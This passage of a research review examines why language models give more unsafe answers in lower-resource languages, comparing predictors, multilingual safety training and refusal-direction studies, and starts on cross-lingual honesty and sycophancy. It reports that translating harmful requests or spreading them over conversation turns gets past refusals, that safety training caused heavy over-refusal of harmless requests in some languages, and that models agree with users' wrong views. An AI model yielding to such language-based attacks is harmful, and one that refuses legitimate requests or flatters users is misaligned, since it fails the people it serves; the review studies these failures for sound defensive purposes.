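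That figure mixes comparisons between models with comparisons between languages. GPT-4o was both more accurate and safer than the smallest Llama model in every language, so part of the correlation reflects better models being safer. An evaluator deciding where to test one model needs to know whether accuracy predicts which languages that model is less safe in. The table shows how well accuracy predicts this, calculated from the published results, along with the same calculation for the three web tiers used by Deng and colleagues.

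| Model | Correlation of unsafe-answer rate with accuracy | Correlation with web tier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| GPT-4o | −0.83 | −0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

With eight languages, a correlation stronger than about ±0.74 occurs by chance one time in twenty. Accuracy was a good predictor in most of the models, but only slightly better than the tiers, and the differences are too small to rely on. GPT-4o's rates all lie between 3% and 8%, so a few different answers could change the order of its languages.

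Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of requests in English, tied with Swahili for the highest rate among its ten languages, and to 1.5% in Bengali. But those rates represent only 12 answers in English and three in Bengali. On AdvBench, a second set of 520 plain requests, the model gave two unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili. Sonnet 4 is therefore weak evidence of a reversal like Grok's, though it does show that accuracy can predict little when a model gives few unsafe answers in any language.

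### Why capability may stand in for composition

Training text presumably affects a model's behaviour through what the model learns from it. An accuracy test in a given language measures that learning directly, so it reflects factors that the language's share of the text omits, such as the text's quality, how often the developer repeated it, and what the model learned from related languages. Anyone with access to a model can run the test, as Atil and colleagues did on GPT-4o and Claude.

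Accuracy can also reflect a developer's priorities. Qwen2.5-14B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was more accurate in Chinese (74%) than in Spanish (72%) or German (70%), and it was safer in Chinese. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, was less accurate and less safe in Chinese than in either European language. All three languages are in the same resource tier. Bengali and Swahili also share a tier, but Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy was 54% in Bengali and 39% in Swahili, with unsafe-answer rates of 15.5% and 39.5%.

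These examples suggest that capability can replace composition as a predictor, but a proper test would need both measures for the same models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) offers some encouragement from another subject, how similar models' answers are to one another in different languages. With both translation ability and resource level in the analysis, translation ability remained a significant predictor and resource level mostly did not. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that models tend to lose less performance in languages in Joshi and colleagues' higher resource classes, but with many exceptions, so measuring ability can add information that resource class doesn't capture.

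A model that is capable in a language may still fail to refuse harmful requests in it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal states distinguish harmful from harmless requests in lower-resource languages, even when the models fail to refuse. Such a model could score well on an accuracy test, and the test would not reveal the failure.

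Conversely, a model with very low accuracy in a language may give fewer unsafe answers because it understands too little to help. Qwen2.5-7B got 35% of the Swahili questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Poor understanding could explain why it answered 17% of the HarmBench requests unsafely in Swahili but 44.5% in Bengali, where it was more accurate. On AdvBench, however, its unsafe rate was higher in Swahili (36%) than in Bengali (28%), so the explanation may not hold.

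Many languages also lack suitable tests. Atil and colleagues had no MMMLU questions in Turkish or Telugu, and Telugu was one of the least safe languages for several of the models they tested. Resource tiers at least cover languages without such tests.

### The case for resource tier

Resource tiers are free to use and often rank languages roughly by the size of their safety gaps. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three small open models on 385 harmful requests translated into 17 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the requests in the top tier, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese, and over 70% in the two lowest tiers. In the bottom tier, which includes Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse about 55% and Aya Expanse 8B about 35%.

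These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. They removed incoherent answers using only automatic checks, such as whether the text was in the right language. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 100% of requests in Yoruba. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, which used different requests, native speakers judged only 11% of its Yoruba answers unsafe. Swahili also broke the pattern, because it was in the third of four tiers, yet Qwen and Aya each answered at least 95% of Swahili requests instead of refusing. Ifebi and colleagues call tier "an imperfect proxy for safety risk".

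Resource tier also correlates with differences in models' internal states. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) used closely matched harmful and harmless requests in nine languages and found that two models' internal states separated them less well in lower-tier languages. Differences in translation quality did not explain this, but about half of the effect disappeared when the researchers also accounted for how finely the tokenizer splits text in each language. This needn't contradict the finding that models recognise harm in lower-resource languages, because closely matched requests are harder to tell apart.

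In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the internal pattern that distinguishes Qwen3-32B's normal behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when playing a character, separately in each of 31 languages. Languages with a larger share of Common Crawl tended to have patterns more similar to the English one (rank correlation 0.77), and two related measures correlated with that share at 0.83 and 0.90.

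Chinese was the exception, with the pattern least like the English one of any high-resource language. Alibaba probably trained Qwen on more Chinese than the web share implies, but using the true share would make the exception more striking. Safety training specific to Chinese might explain it, but Yoo and colleagues say they can't test such explanations without the training data.

Resource tier may also predict cross-lingual safety gaps because it tracks shortages of safety data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined 20 datasets and found that problems with their quality and availability mostly followed resource tier, from French through Swahili to Hausa.

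There may also be less of a cross-lingual gap left to predict. The same audit cites Marx and Dunaiski (2026), who found that simply translating a harmful request into a low-resource language had largely stopped working on the newer models they tested. Attacks spread over several conversation turns still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time.

### Tool calls on harmful requests

Some of the best evidence for a link with resource level comes from models that can use tools. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, each with the URL of a web page that would help. The models could fetch the page or decline. The language of the request varied, while the system instructions and the page stayed in English.

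Across all ten models, the share of harmful requests that led to a fetch rose from 46.9% in English to an average of 67.4% in six other languages. A fetch is a step towards harm rather than a harmful answer, so this increase isn't a safety gap in the usual sense. To check whether other languages made models more likely to use the tool for any request, the researchers repeated the test on eight of the models with harmless requests to summarise the same pages.

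| Models and requests | English | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models, harmful requests | 61.7% | 83.1% | 92.2% |
| Four small open models, harmless requests | 97.2% | 96.2% | 93.7% |
| Four commercial models, harmful requests | 39.1% | 43.4% | 73.3% |
| Four commercial models, harmless requests | 95.5% | 94.7% | 95.3% |

The fetch rate for harmless requests hardly changed. In English, the small models fetched pages for harmless requests 35.5 percentage points more often than for harmful ones, but in Igbo the difference was only 1.4 points.

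Translation errors explain only a little of the rise. In Igbo, the increase over English across the ten models fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points when the researchers kept only the 202 requests that three judge models accepted as faithful translations. When they had a different model retranslate the requests and reran the four commercial models, the increase fell from 34.2 to 29.7 points in Igbo but from 4.3 to 1.0 in Hindi, so the commercial models' Hindi result is much less secure.

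The researchers also asked the models to summarise each harmful request in English without using tools. The small models identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Many of their fetches in these languages must therefore have been for requests they hadn't understood. After fetching a page, they gave harmful answers less often in these languages than in English (52.7% against 64.3%). The commercial models understood more, and their rate of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in these languages. Resource level predicted more fetching in both groups, but whether more of the answers were harmful depended on the models' capability.

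The study also gives the size of each language in mC4, an older public web corpus. Across the seven languages, those with more text tend to show a smaller increase in fetching (rank correlation −0.86). Without English, whose increase is zero by definition, the correlation is −0.77, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only six languages.

Some models depart from the trend, including two from Google. Gemma-4-31B fetched pages for 34% of harmful requests in English and 35% to 40% in the four low-resource languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 40% in English, 48% in Igbo, and 100% in Lao and Haitian Creole. Neither the developer nor the amount of web text would have predicted both results.

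### The predictors compared

None of these predictors is reliable enough to replace safety testing. For an evaluator who has access to a model but not its language composition, measured accuracy seems to be the best predictor in languages that have an accuracy test, with resource tier as the fallback for the rest. The correlations below are with unsafe-answer rates, so a useful predictor has a strongly negative correlation.

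| Predictor | What it needs | How well it did | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource tier | Public web statistics | −0.66 to −0.93 in five of the six models tested by Atil and colleagues | Grok, Claude Sonnet 4 and the original Apertus models; can't rank languages within a tier |
| Model's own language composition | Open data or disclosure by the developer | −0.88 for Apertus-v1.5-8B | Near zero for the original Apertus models; no clear gain over tiers so far |
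| Accuracy in the language | Access to the model and a translated test | −0.72 to −0.98 in the same five models | Claude Sonnet 4; many languages have no test; very low accuracy can hide a lack of refusals |
| Developer | Results for the developer's earlier models | Separates models that differ greatly in the same language, as in Albanian | New developers; changes between versions; Google's two models in Lao |
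| Other developers' results on the same requests | Answers from several other models in each language | Score of 0.863 for an unseen developer in the test by Zhang and colleagues | Mainly identifies risky requests; language alone scored 0.541 |

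## Whether safety data in more languages closes the gap

A link between a language's resource tier and unsafe answers fits two explanations. Pretraining may have included too little Swahili, for example, for the model to learn when to refuse in it. Or the model may process Swahili well enough, but its developer trained it on few Swahili examples of refusing.

Experiments can separate the two by changing one and leaving the other alone. Researchers have mostly changed the safety data, which is much cheaper.

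### The early case for blaming pretraining

The first results conflicted. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on automatically generated safety examples in several languages and reported that unsafe answers fell substantially, which suggests that safety data had been missing. Three months later, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Language Barrier* that the bottleneck was in pretraining.

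Shen's team started from the base version of Meta's Llama 2 7B, before any safety training. They trained it on HH-RLHF, a public English dataset in which people had marked the better of two answers. They used machine translation to produce the same examples in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They trained one version of the model with supervised fine-tuning, and another with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers. They compared these with Meta's own chat version, whose safety data Meta hasn't described in detail.

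They measured the share of answers that were relevant to the request and the share of relevant answers that were harmful. These correspond to C and H in the formula U = C × H, used earlier to explain why Zulu can look safer than Polish.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Relevant, high-resource | Harmful if relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource | Harmful if relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
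| Base | 33.0% | 77.4% | 24.8% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuned in ten languages | 37.8% | 57.4% | 28.2% | 70.6% |
| With reinforcement learning | 33.8% | 66.0% | 23.6% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 90.8% | 35.6% | 36.8% | 57.0% |

The base model's relevant answers were harmful about equally often in high-resource and low-resource languages. Fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points in the high-resource languages and by 10 in the low-resource ones. Adding reinforcement learning undid some of that progress, and the reward model's low accuracy may explain this. It picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages and 49% of the time, no better than chance, in low-resource ones.

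Shen and colleagues found that the difference between the groups appeared only after safety training. Because the safety data was balanced, they concluded that the cause was the scarcity of low-resource text in pretraining. To test this, they gave the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. In low-resource languages, its harmful rate was 68.2% instead of 70.6%.

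That check supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because the extra pretraining made the model slightly safer in both groups of languages. ALMA's rate was also 2.4 points lower in the high-resource languages (55.0% instead of 57.4%), so the difference between the groups stayed at 13.2 points.

The argument by elimination also assumes that the same examples are equally useful in every language. A small translation model produced the Kamba and Igbo versions, and bad translations would weaken the safety training regardless of what the model being trained had learned in pretraining. The training was also weak in languages such as English and Spanish, where it left 57% of relevant answers harmful, so it can't show what good safety data would do in Igbo.

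The size of the gap again depends on the measure. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a rough share of all requests that got a harmful answer, which is the usual measure. For the fine-tuned model, this share is about 22% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones, so there was hardly any gap. The reward model's failure is the strongest evidence in the study that the model was too weak in low-resource languages, because safety training can't work well if the reward model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

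### Training existing models on 44 languages

Much better safety data now exists. Neuwinger and colleagues, whose MSafeTemp test supplied the results for Apertus and Olmo, also used their templates to make training data. They turned 2,000 harmful English requests from a public dataset into harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, in 44 languages. None of the requests came from HarmBench, which they kept for testing.

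They trained existing models in two steps and left the original pretraining as it was. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, where refusals made up about 10% of the training signal for Apertus, answers to harmless requests 16%, and general instructions the rest. In the second step, the model wrote several answers to each request, and the team trained it to prefer refusals to unsafe answers and helpful answers to needless refusals. For Apertus, about nine in ten of these comparisons involved harmless requests, because after the first step the model seldom gave unsafe answers to compare.

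The table shows the results before and after both steps. The averages cover 60 languages, including English, and count only usable replies. The mathematics column reports accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe, average | Over-refusal, average | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 5.5% → 0.9% | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
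| Olmo-3-7B | 1.3% → 0.3% | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% → 0.2% | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Olmo's safety gap shrank from about 20 points to under 3, Llama's from 6 to 2, and Apertus's from 5 to about half a point. Starting from the Apertus base model instead of the finished assistant gave nearly the same final rate, 1.5%, so the result doesn't depend on the developers' earlier safety training.

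The test requests came from the same template system as the training data, which may make the trained models look safer than they are. On the separate set of requests that Deng and colleagues wrote, Llama's average rate of unsafe answers outside English still fell, from 3.3% to 0.9%. Apertus had little room to improve on that set, and its rate went from 2.1% to 2.3% after the first step. When two other judge models checked a sample of answers from Apertus and Llama, their ratings also showed large falls in unsafe answers on both of the study's own test sets.

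### Languages left out of the safety data

The training data did not include 16 of the test languages. If safety had to be taught separately in each language, the models should have stayed unsafe in those 16.

| Languages | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 in the safety data, besides English | 10.2% → 1.1% | 24.3% → 2.8% | 16.0% → 2.0% |
| 16 left out | 11.0% → 2.3% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
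| Yoruba (included) | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
| Amharic (included) | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
| Hausa (left out) | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu (left out) | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |

On average, the models improved almost as much in the languages left out of the training data. Some of these have close relatives in the data, as Bosnian does in Croatian and Serbian. That can't fully explain the improvement, because Apertus's rate also fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque, which has no known relatives, and from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian.

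Hausa and Zulu are the exceptions for Apertus. Its average in the remaining 14 languages is 1.4%, barely above the 1.1% for languages in the training data. Yoruba and Zulu both have very little text in Apertus's pretraining data, but Yoruba's rate fell to 1.2% with safety examples, while Zulu, which had none, stayed near 10%.

This suggests that a model can apply refusals learned in other languages to a language with enough pretraining text, but may need safety examples in the language itself when there is very little. Two languages in one model are weak evidence for this, though, and Olmo did well in Zulu without any Zulu safety examples.

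### What the training cost

Olmo became much safer partly by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Its over-refusal rate stayed at about 10% in English but rose from 0.3% to 45% in Swahili and from 1% to 36% in Korean. A model that refuses nearly half of harmless Swahili requests isn't much use to Swahili speakers, so its low unsafe-answer rate shouldn't count as a full success.

The first training step caused this rise, and the second reversed only part of it. In Apertus, average over-refusal ended lower than it began, but in Yoruba it rose from 0% to 27%. So some of the apparent success in Yoruba also came from indiscriminate refusal. In Hausa and Zulu, none of Apertus's usable replies to harmless requests were refusals, which fits the idea that the model did not learn to refuse in those languages.

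Pretraining text may also affect over-refusal. Of the three models, Olmo, whose developers filtered its web text for English, ended with by far the highest average over-refusal rate. Perhaps a model can learn to refuse in a language from safety data alone but needs ordinary text in that language to learn which requests to refuse. This is only a guess, because the models differ in many other ways.

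All three models also got worse at mathematics, by 7 to 16 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the cause is the quality of the general instruction data they mixed in. Another of their runs supports this, since training the Olmo base model on the safety data alone raised its mathematics score from 75.4% to 81.6%. But the same training lowered the scores of the Apertus and Llama base models by 6 to 7 points, so the safety data may also do some harm.

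### Whether pretraining still matters

In these experiments, later training removed most of the safety gap, so the pretraining mix alone does not determine it. Olmo is the clearest case, since its disclosed mix had almost no non-English text and its average gap still fell below 3 points.

They don't show that pretraining text is irrelevant, because no run changed it. Both kinds of data could matter, and the effect of each could depend on the other. These invented unsafe-answer rates for one language show how:

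| | No safety examples in the language | Many safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Little pretraining text | 20% | 3% |
| Plenty of pretraining text | 8% | 1% |

In this example, extra pretraining text cuts the rate by 12 points when there are no safety examples in the language, but by only 2 when there are many. Pretraining would therefore seem much more important in a comparison of models without multilingual safety data than in a comparison of models with it. Neuwinger and colleagues measured the change across the top row. An experiment covering all four cells would be more informative and might be affordable with small models.

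Their main results also don't include a model trained on the same requests in English only, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from having 44 languages and how much from having more and better safety data. Olmo's results suggest that the added languages mattered, because it already gave unsafe answers to only 1.3% of the English requests, and that safety had clearly not carried over to Korean or Thai.

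Pretraining composition may remain a good predictor even after the gap has almost closed. Across the 13 languages used earlier for the ordering test, the rank correlation between a language's share of FineWeb-2 and Apertus-8B's unsafe-answer rate was −0.50 before this training, counting only usable replies, and −0.77 after it, recalculated from the published rates. But apart from Zulu, the rates after training range only from 0.4% in Chinese to 1.5% in Bengali, and these differences are too small to matter much to anyone choosing which languages to test.

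Post-training can also make a model worse in a language, as it did for Olmo in Amharic. Adding safety data in a language the model has barely learned therefore risks the same result, so developers need to test the model in that language again afterwards.

### A refusal signal that languages share

Studies of models' internal states offer an explanation for why safety examples in Croatian or Hindi would make a model safer in Basque. Each layer of a model represents a request as a long list of numbers. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages. The average difference between the two kinds of request acts as a refusal signal, and models refuse more when it is stronger.

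The refusal signal was much the same in every language where a model already refused reliably. Strengthening the English signal in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most of the other languages, and signals measured in German and Thai worked about as well. A model therefore doesn't seem to have a separate refusal mechanism for each language, which would explain why safety training can spread to languages it doesn't include.

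Yoruba was the exception again. Strengthening the English signal roughly halved Gemma's compliance there, but the model still complied with 28% of harmful requests, down from 58%.

If the signal is shared, models must refuse less outside English for another reason. Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. They measured this separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai.

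This can't be the full explanation, because Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though the model failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The researchers attribute Yoruba's score to its harmful requests being tightly bunched but not well separated from harmless ones. That is plausible, but it also makes the score a poor predictor of which languages are unsafe.

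### Where the shared signal weakens

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table includes each language's resource class from Joshi and colleagues, where 5 is the best resourced.

| Language | Resource class | Complied with harmful requests | Separation of harmful and harmless requests |
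|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Compliance rises steadily as a language's resource class falls, but compliance figures overstate the danger because they count every answer that wasn't a refusal. In Belarusian, only about 16% of answers were harmful, and in Bashkir and Tajik many answers could have been useless.

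Strengthening the English signal reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The signals measured in Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on refusals in any of the four languages tested, including their own. Ivanova concludes that languages in which a model already refuses fairly well share the signal, and that it is weaker in languages where refusals are rarer.

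Tajik's result also shows the risk of relying on related languages. Tajik is close enough to Persian that speakers of the two can largely understand each other, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic and Persian in the Arabic script. Belarusian is close to Russian and shares its script. The difference in script may have kept the model from applying what it learned from Persian to Tajik, though a comparison of two languages can't establish that.

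The study covers one model and relies on machine translation. The person who checked the translations knew Russian, Turkish and Persian but was not proficient in the three languages tested, so some requests, particularly those in Bashkir, may have been garbled.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise a request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tries to distinguish these causes in three open models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 79% in medium-resource ones and 44% in low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they answered most requests of both kinds there.

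The researchers scored each request by how strongly it triggered a harmfulness signal they had measured in high-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This held even in some languages where the models rarely refused.

The trouble was that all the scores were lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when a request scores above 6. In English, harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones 2, so it refuses the right ones. In Amharic, harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones 1. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but most of the harmful requests fall short of 6 and get an answer. (The numbers are invented, but the study found a downward shift of this kind in all three models.)

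If this is right, a little data in each language should help a lot. The team used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to decide when to strengthen the signal, without retraining the model. In six low-resource languages, the average difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. For Llama, using examples only from high-resource languages reduced the difference, so the method needed examples in the language itself.

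For Qwen, the method had correctly flagged about two-thirds of the harmful requests that still got through, but strengthening the signal hadn't produced a refusal.

The percentages are also weaker evidence that models recognise harm than they appear. The harmless requests came from a general collection of everyday instructions, so a model could separate them from the harmful ones by topic, for example by detecting words about weapons, without identifying anyone's intent. Closely matched requests, like those in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, are a harder test. A model may detect that a Yoruba request is about fraud but not whether the person wants to commit it or avoid it. That would also help explain why Apertus began refusing so many harmless requests in Yoruba after safety training in that language.

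Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, used the idea of a shared mechanism to retrain models more selectively. They looked for connections inside each model that are active when it refuses, and found a small set that English shares with other languages. Models tended to be safer in languages that shared more of these connections with English. The team then retrained only the parameters involved in refusing, which make up under 1% of the model.

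On the requests from Deng and colleagues, this method reduced Gemma 2 9B's unsafe-answer rate from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili. Ordinary fine-tuning, one of the comparison methods, lowered the Swahili rate only to 12.4% and raised the Bengali rate to 23.2%. The benefit of safety data therefore depends heavily on how a developer uses it, and one failed attempt at multilingual safety training is weak evidence that pretraining is the cause.

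None of these studies can link its findings to the amount of training text in each language, because the developers of Qwen, Gemma and Llama haven't published those amounts.

### Which languages have safety data

If missing safety data causes much of the gap, it would help to know which languages lack it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, the audit mentioned earlier, examined public datasets in French, Swahili and Hausa, which it treats as high-, mid- and low-resource. It assessed each language within a dataset separately, because a dataset listed as covering 14 languages may contain only a few hundred machine-translated requests in one of them.

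They looked for six kinds of problem: translated material described as native, missing or low agreement between annotators, restricted access, missing types of harm, reuse of the same text in several datasets, and lower measured quality than in other languages. The problems were only partly related to a language's resource level.

One project translated safety policies into Swahili and Hausa by the same process. The Swahili translations scored 93 for quality, while the Hausa ones scored 66, below the project's own threshold for acceptance. Developers who train on such data would give a model worse examples in Hausa than in Swahili, even if the number of examples were the same.

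Other results don't follow resource level. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators agreed more in Hausa (kappa 0.75) than in Swahili (0.55). Native speakers had written most of the material in five of the seven Hausa datasets, but in only three of the eight French ones. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native material on self-harm or sexual content, although their resource levels differ.

Counting datasets can mislead as well. Swahili had ten, more than French, but one of them, with 101,014 items, merges three others that the audit had already counted. Nearly all the native Hausa and Swahili material is labelled social-media posts, mainly for detecting hate speech. Such posts can help train a filter, but they don't show an assistant how to decline a request for help with a crime. French had a dataset of about 43,000 examples with both requests and responses.

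One person graded each dataset, and three languages are too few to establish how safety data relates to resource level in general. The audit shows why resource tier is an ambiguous predictor. A low tier often means poor safety data as well as little pretraining text, but a language can have one without the other, and the type of harm can matter as much as the language. The audit covers only public datasets. OpenAI, Google and other developers may have private safety data in Hausa or Swahili, and outsiders can't tell from a language's resource tier whether they do.

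## Honesty across languages

A model that refuses every harmful request in Swahili can still mislead Swahili speakers with false claims. If scarce training text weakens refusals in a language, it might weaken honesty too. But a model can mislead people in at least three ways, and studies often merge them. Scarce text explains some better than others.

A model may state a falsehood because it didn't learn the truth from its pretraining text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that OLMo-7B, an early Olmo model, mostly recalled facts that appeared often in its pretraining text, whatever the language. It also recalled some facts that were rare in other languages, especially facts involving names, because it had learned them from English.

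A model may also be able to answer correctly but agree with the user's wrong answer instead, a failure known as sycophancy. Later training is a more likely cause than language composition, because developers reward answers that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. Language composition could still matter if a model learns to keep its correct answers when users disagree in English, but this doesn't carry over to other languages.

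A model may also misreport its confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. Having little training text in a language makes a model less accurate in that language, but it can stay well calibrated by being less sure. Later training strongly affects how sure it is.

There is much less evidence on honesty across languages than on refusal. The review of 50 studies by Lemofouet and colleagues included only work focused on safety, adversarial robustness, toxicity or content moderation, which excluded studies of honesty alone. Neuwinger and colleagues tested refusal in 60 languages on models with public training data. Comparisons of sycophancy, hallucination or calibration across languages have instead relied on stand-ins for the language composition of training data, such as Common Crawl shares and resource tiers. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*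 (2026) released data in 215 languages but measured models in only four: English, German, Danish and Icelandic.

### False statements in long answers

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (2024), Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared them with Wikipedia. Hallucination rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages.

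A larger study found no such pattern. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions about Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, then collected long answers from 11 small open models. They trained another model to compare each answer with the article and mark the false parts. Because this detector makes mistakes, they corrected its count:

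hallucination rate = (P × D) / (R × N).

D is the number of tokens the detector marked as false, and N is the total number of tokens in all the answers. P is the share of marked tokens that are false, and R is the share of false tokens that the detector marks. Suppose the detector marks 12,000 of 100,000 tokens, with P at 0.6 and R at 0.8. The estimate is then 9,000 false tokens, or 9% of the total.

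The models' average rates were between 7% and 12%. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate (5.8%), and Hebrew had the highest (16.8%). A language's rate did not correlate with its share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia.

That counts against the idea that scarce text causes more hallucination, but the estimates for small languages are uncertain. People labelled false passages in only five languages, all high-resource. For the other 25, the researchers estimated P and R from errors planted by GPT-4. In the five languages where they could compare the two methods, the resulting rates correlated at 0.83, which supports the estimates for German or Turkish but is little evidence about Sindhi. If P were really 0.4 in the example above, the rate would be 6% instead of 9%. An error of that size could easily change the languages' ranking.

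The questions also differed between languages, since each set came from that language's own Wikipedia. This avoids asking questions about American culture in Sindhi, but a small Wikipedia's questions may be easier if it mostly covers famous subjects.

The models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers had more false tokens in total, though not at a higher rate. At a rate of 10%, a 300-token answer has 30 false tokens and a 100-token answer has 10. The measure ignores what an answer leaves out, so a short, vague answer can score very well.

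Models that officially support more languages hallucinated more (correlation 0.88). The reported p-value of 0.049 implies only five data points, so this is weak evidence that adding languages makes a model less truthful.

### Translated tests of truthfulness

TruthfulQA is an English test of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. More training text doesn't necessarily improve scores, because the text contains those misconceptions too.

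Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had professionals translate the TruthfulQA benchmark into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The researchers tested six base models and the six assistants built from them. The table gives average truthfulness scores, with languages ordered from most to least resourced.

| Models and scoring | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
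|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants, judge model | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Assistants, multiple choice | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Base models, judge model | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |

The first row fits the scarce-text explanation. In the second row, only Basque stands out. The judge agreed with human raters more closely than the multiple-choice scores did, so the first row deserves more weight. However, Basque is the only one of these languages without a close relative, and its drop may be due as much to that as to a lack of text.

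The base models look less truthful in English than in Galician because they answer "I have no comment" more often in Galician, and TruthfulQA counts that as truthful. Human raters judged 36% of the Llama 3 70B base model's English answers truthful, compared with 60% of its Galician ones. But they rated 98% of the English answers informative, compared with 71% of the Galician ones. In Basque, the base models seldom declined to comment and instead repeated misconceptions, such as the claim that cutting an earthworm in half makes two earthworms.

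About two-thirds of the questions depend on a time or place, often the United States. One asks what it is illegal to do to a flag there. The translators kept these questions so that every language had the same test. All the assistants did worse on them than on universal questions. Scores in Basque therefore partly measure knowledge of American life, and a high score wouldn't show that a model is truthful about the Basque Country.

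Translation quality had little effect on the assistants' average scores. Machine translation changed them by at most one point in each language, although the judge's labels changed on about 100 questions in each comparison. In *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024), native speakers approved 96.4% of GPT-4's translations in a test covering nine widely used languages. Neither result guarantees good translations for *Uhura* (2024), which extends TruthfulQA to languages including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu.

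### Agreeing with the user

In the broadest study of sycophancy, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (June 2026), Shah, Singh and colleagues tested six open models in 38 languages on opinions about 33 topics, from diets to tax evasion. They translated 150 prompts per topic into each language.

The models didn't write anything. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that declined or disagreed, then calculated how probable the model found each:

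S = (1/N) × Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the tokens before it).

Dividing by N, the number of tokens, keeps longer replies from scoring lower just because they are longer. If the agreeing reply scores −1.2 and the other −1.5, the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt.

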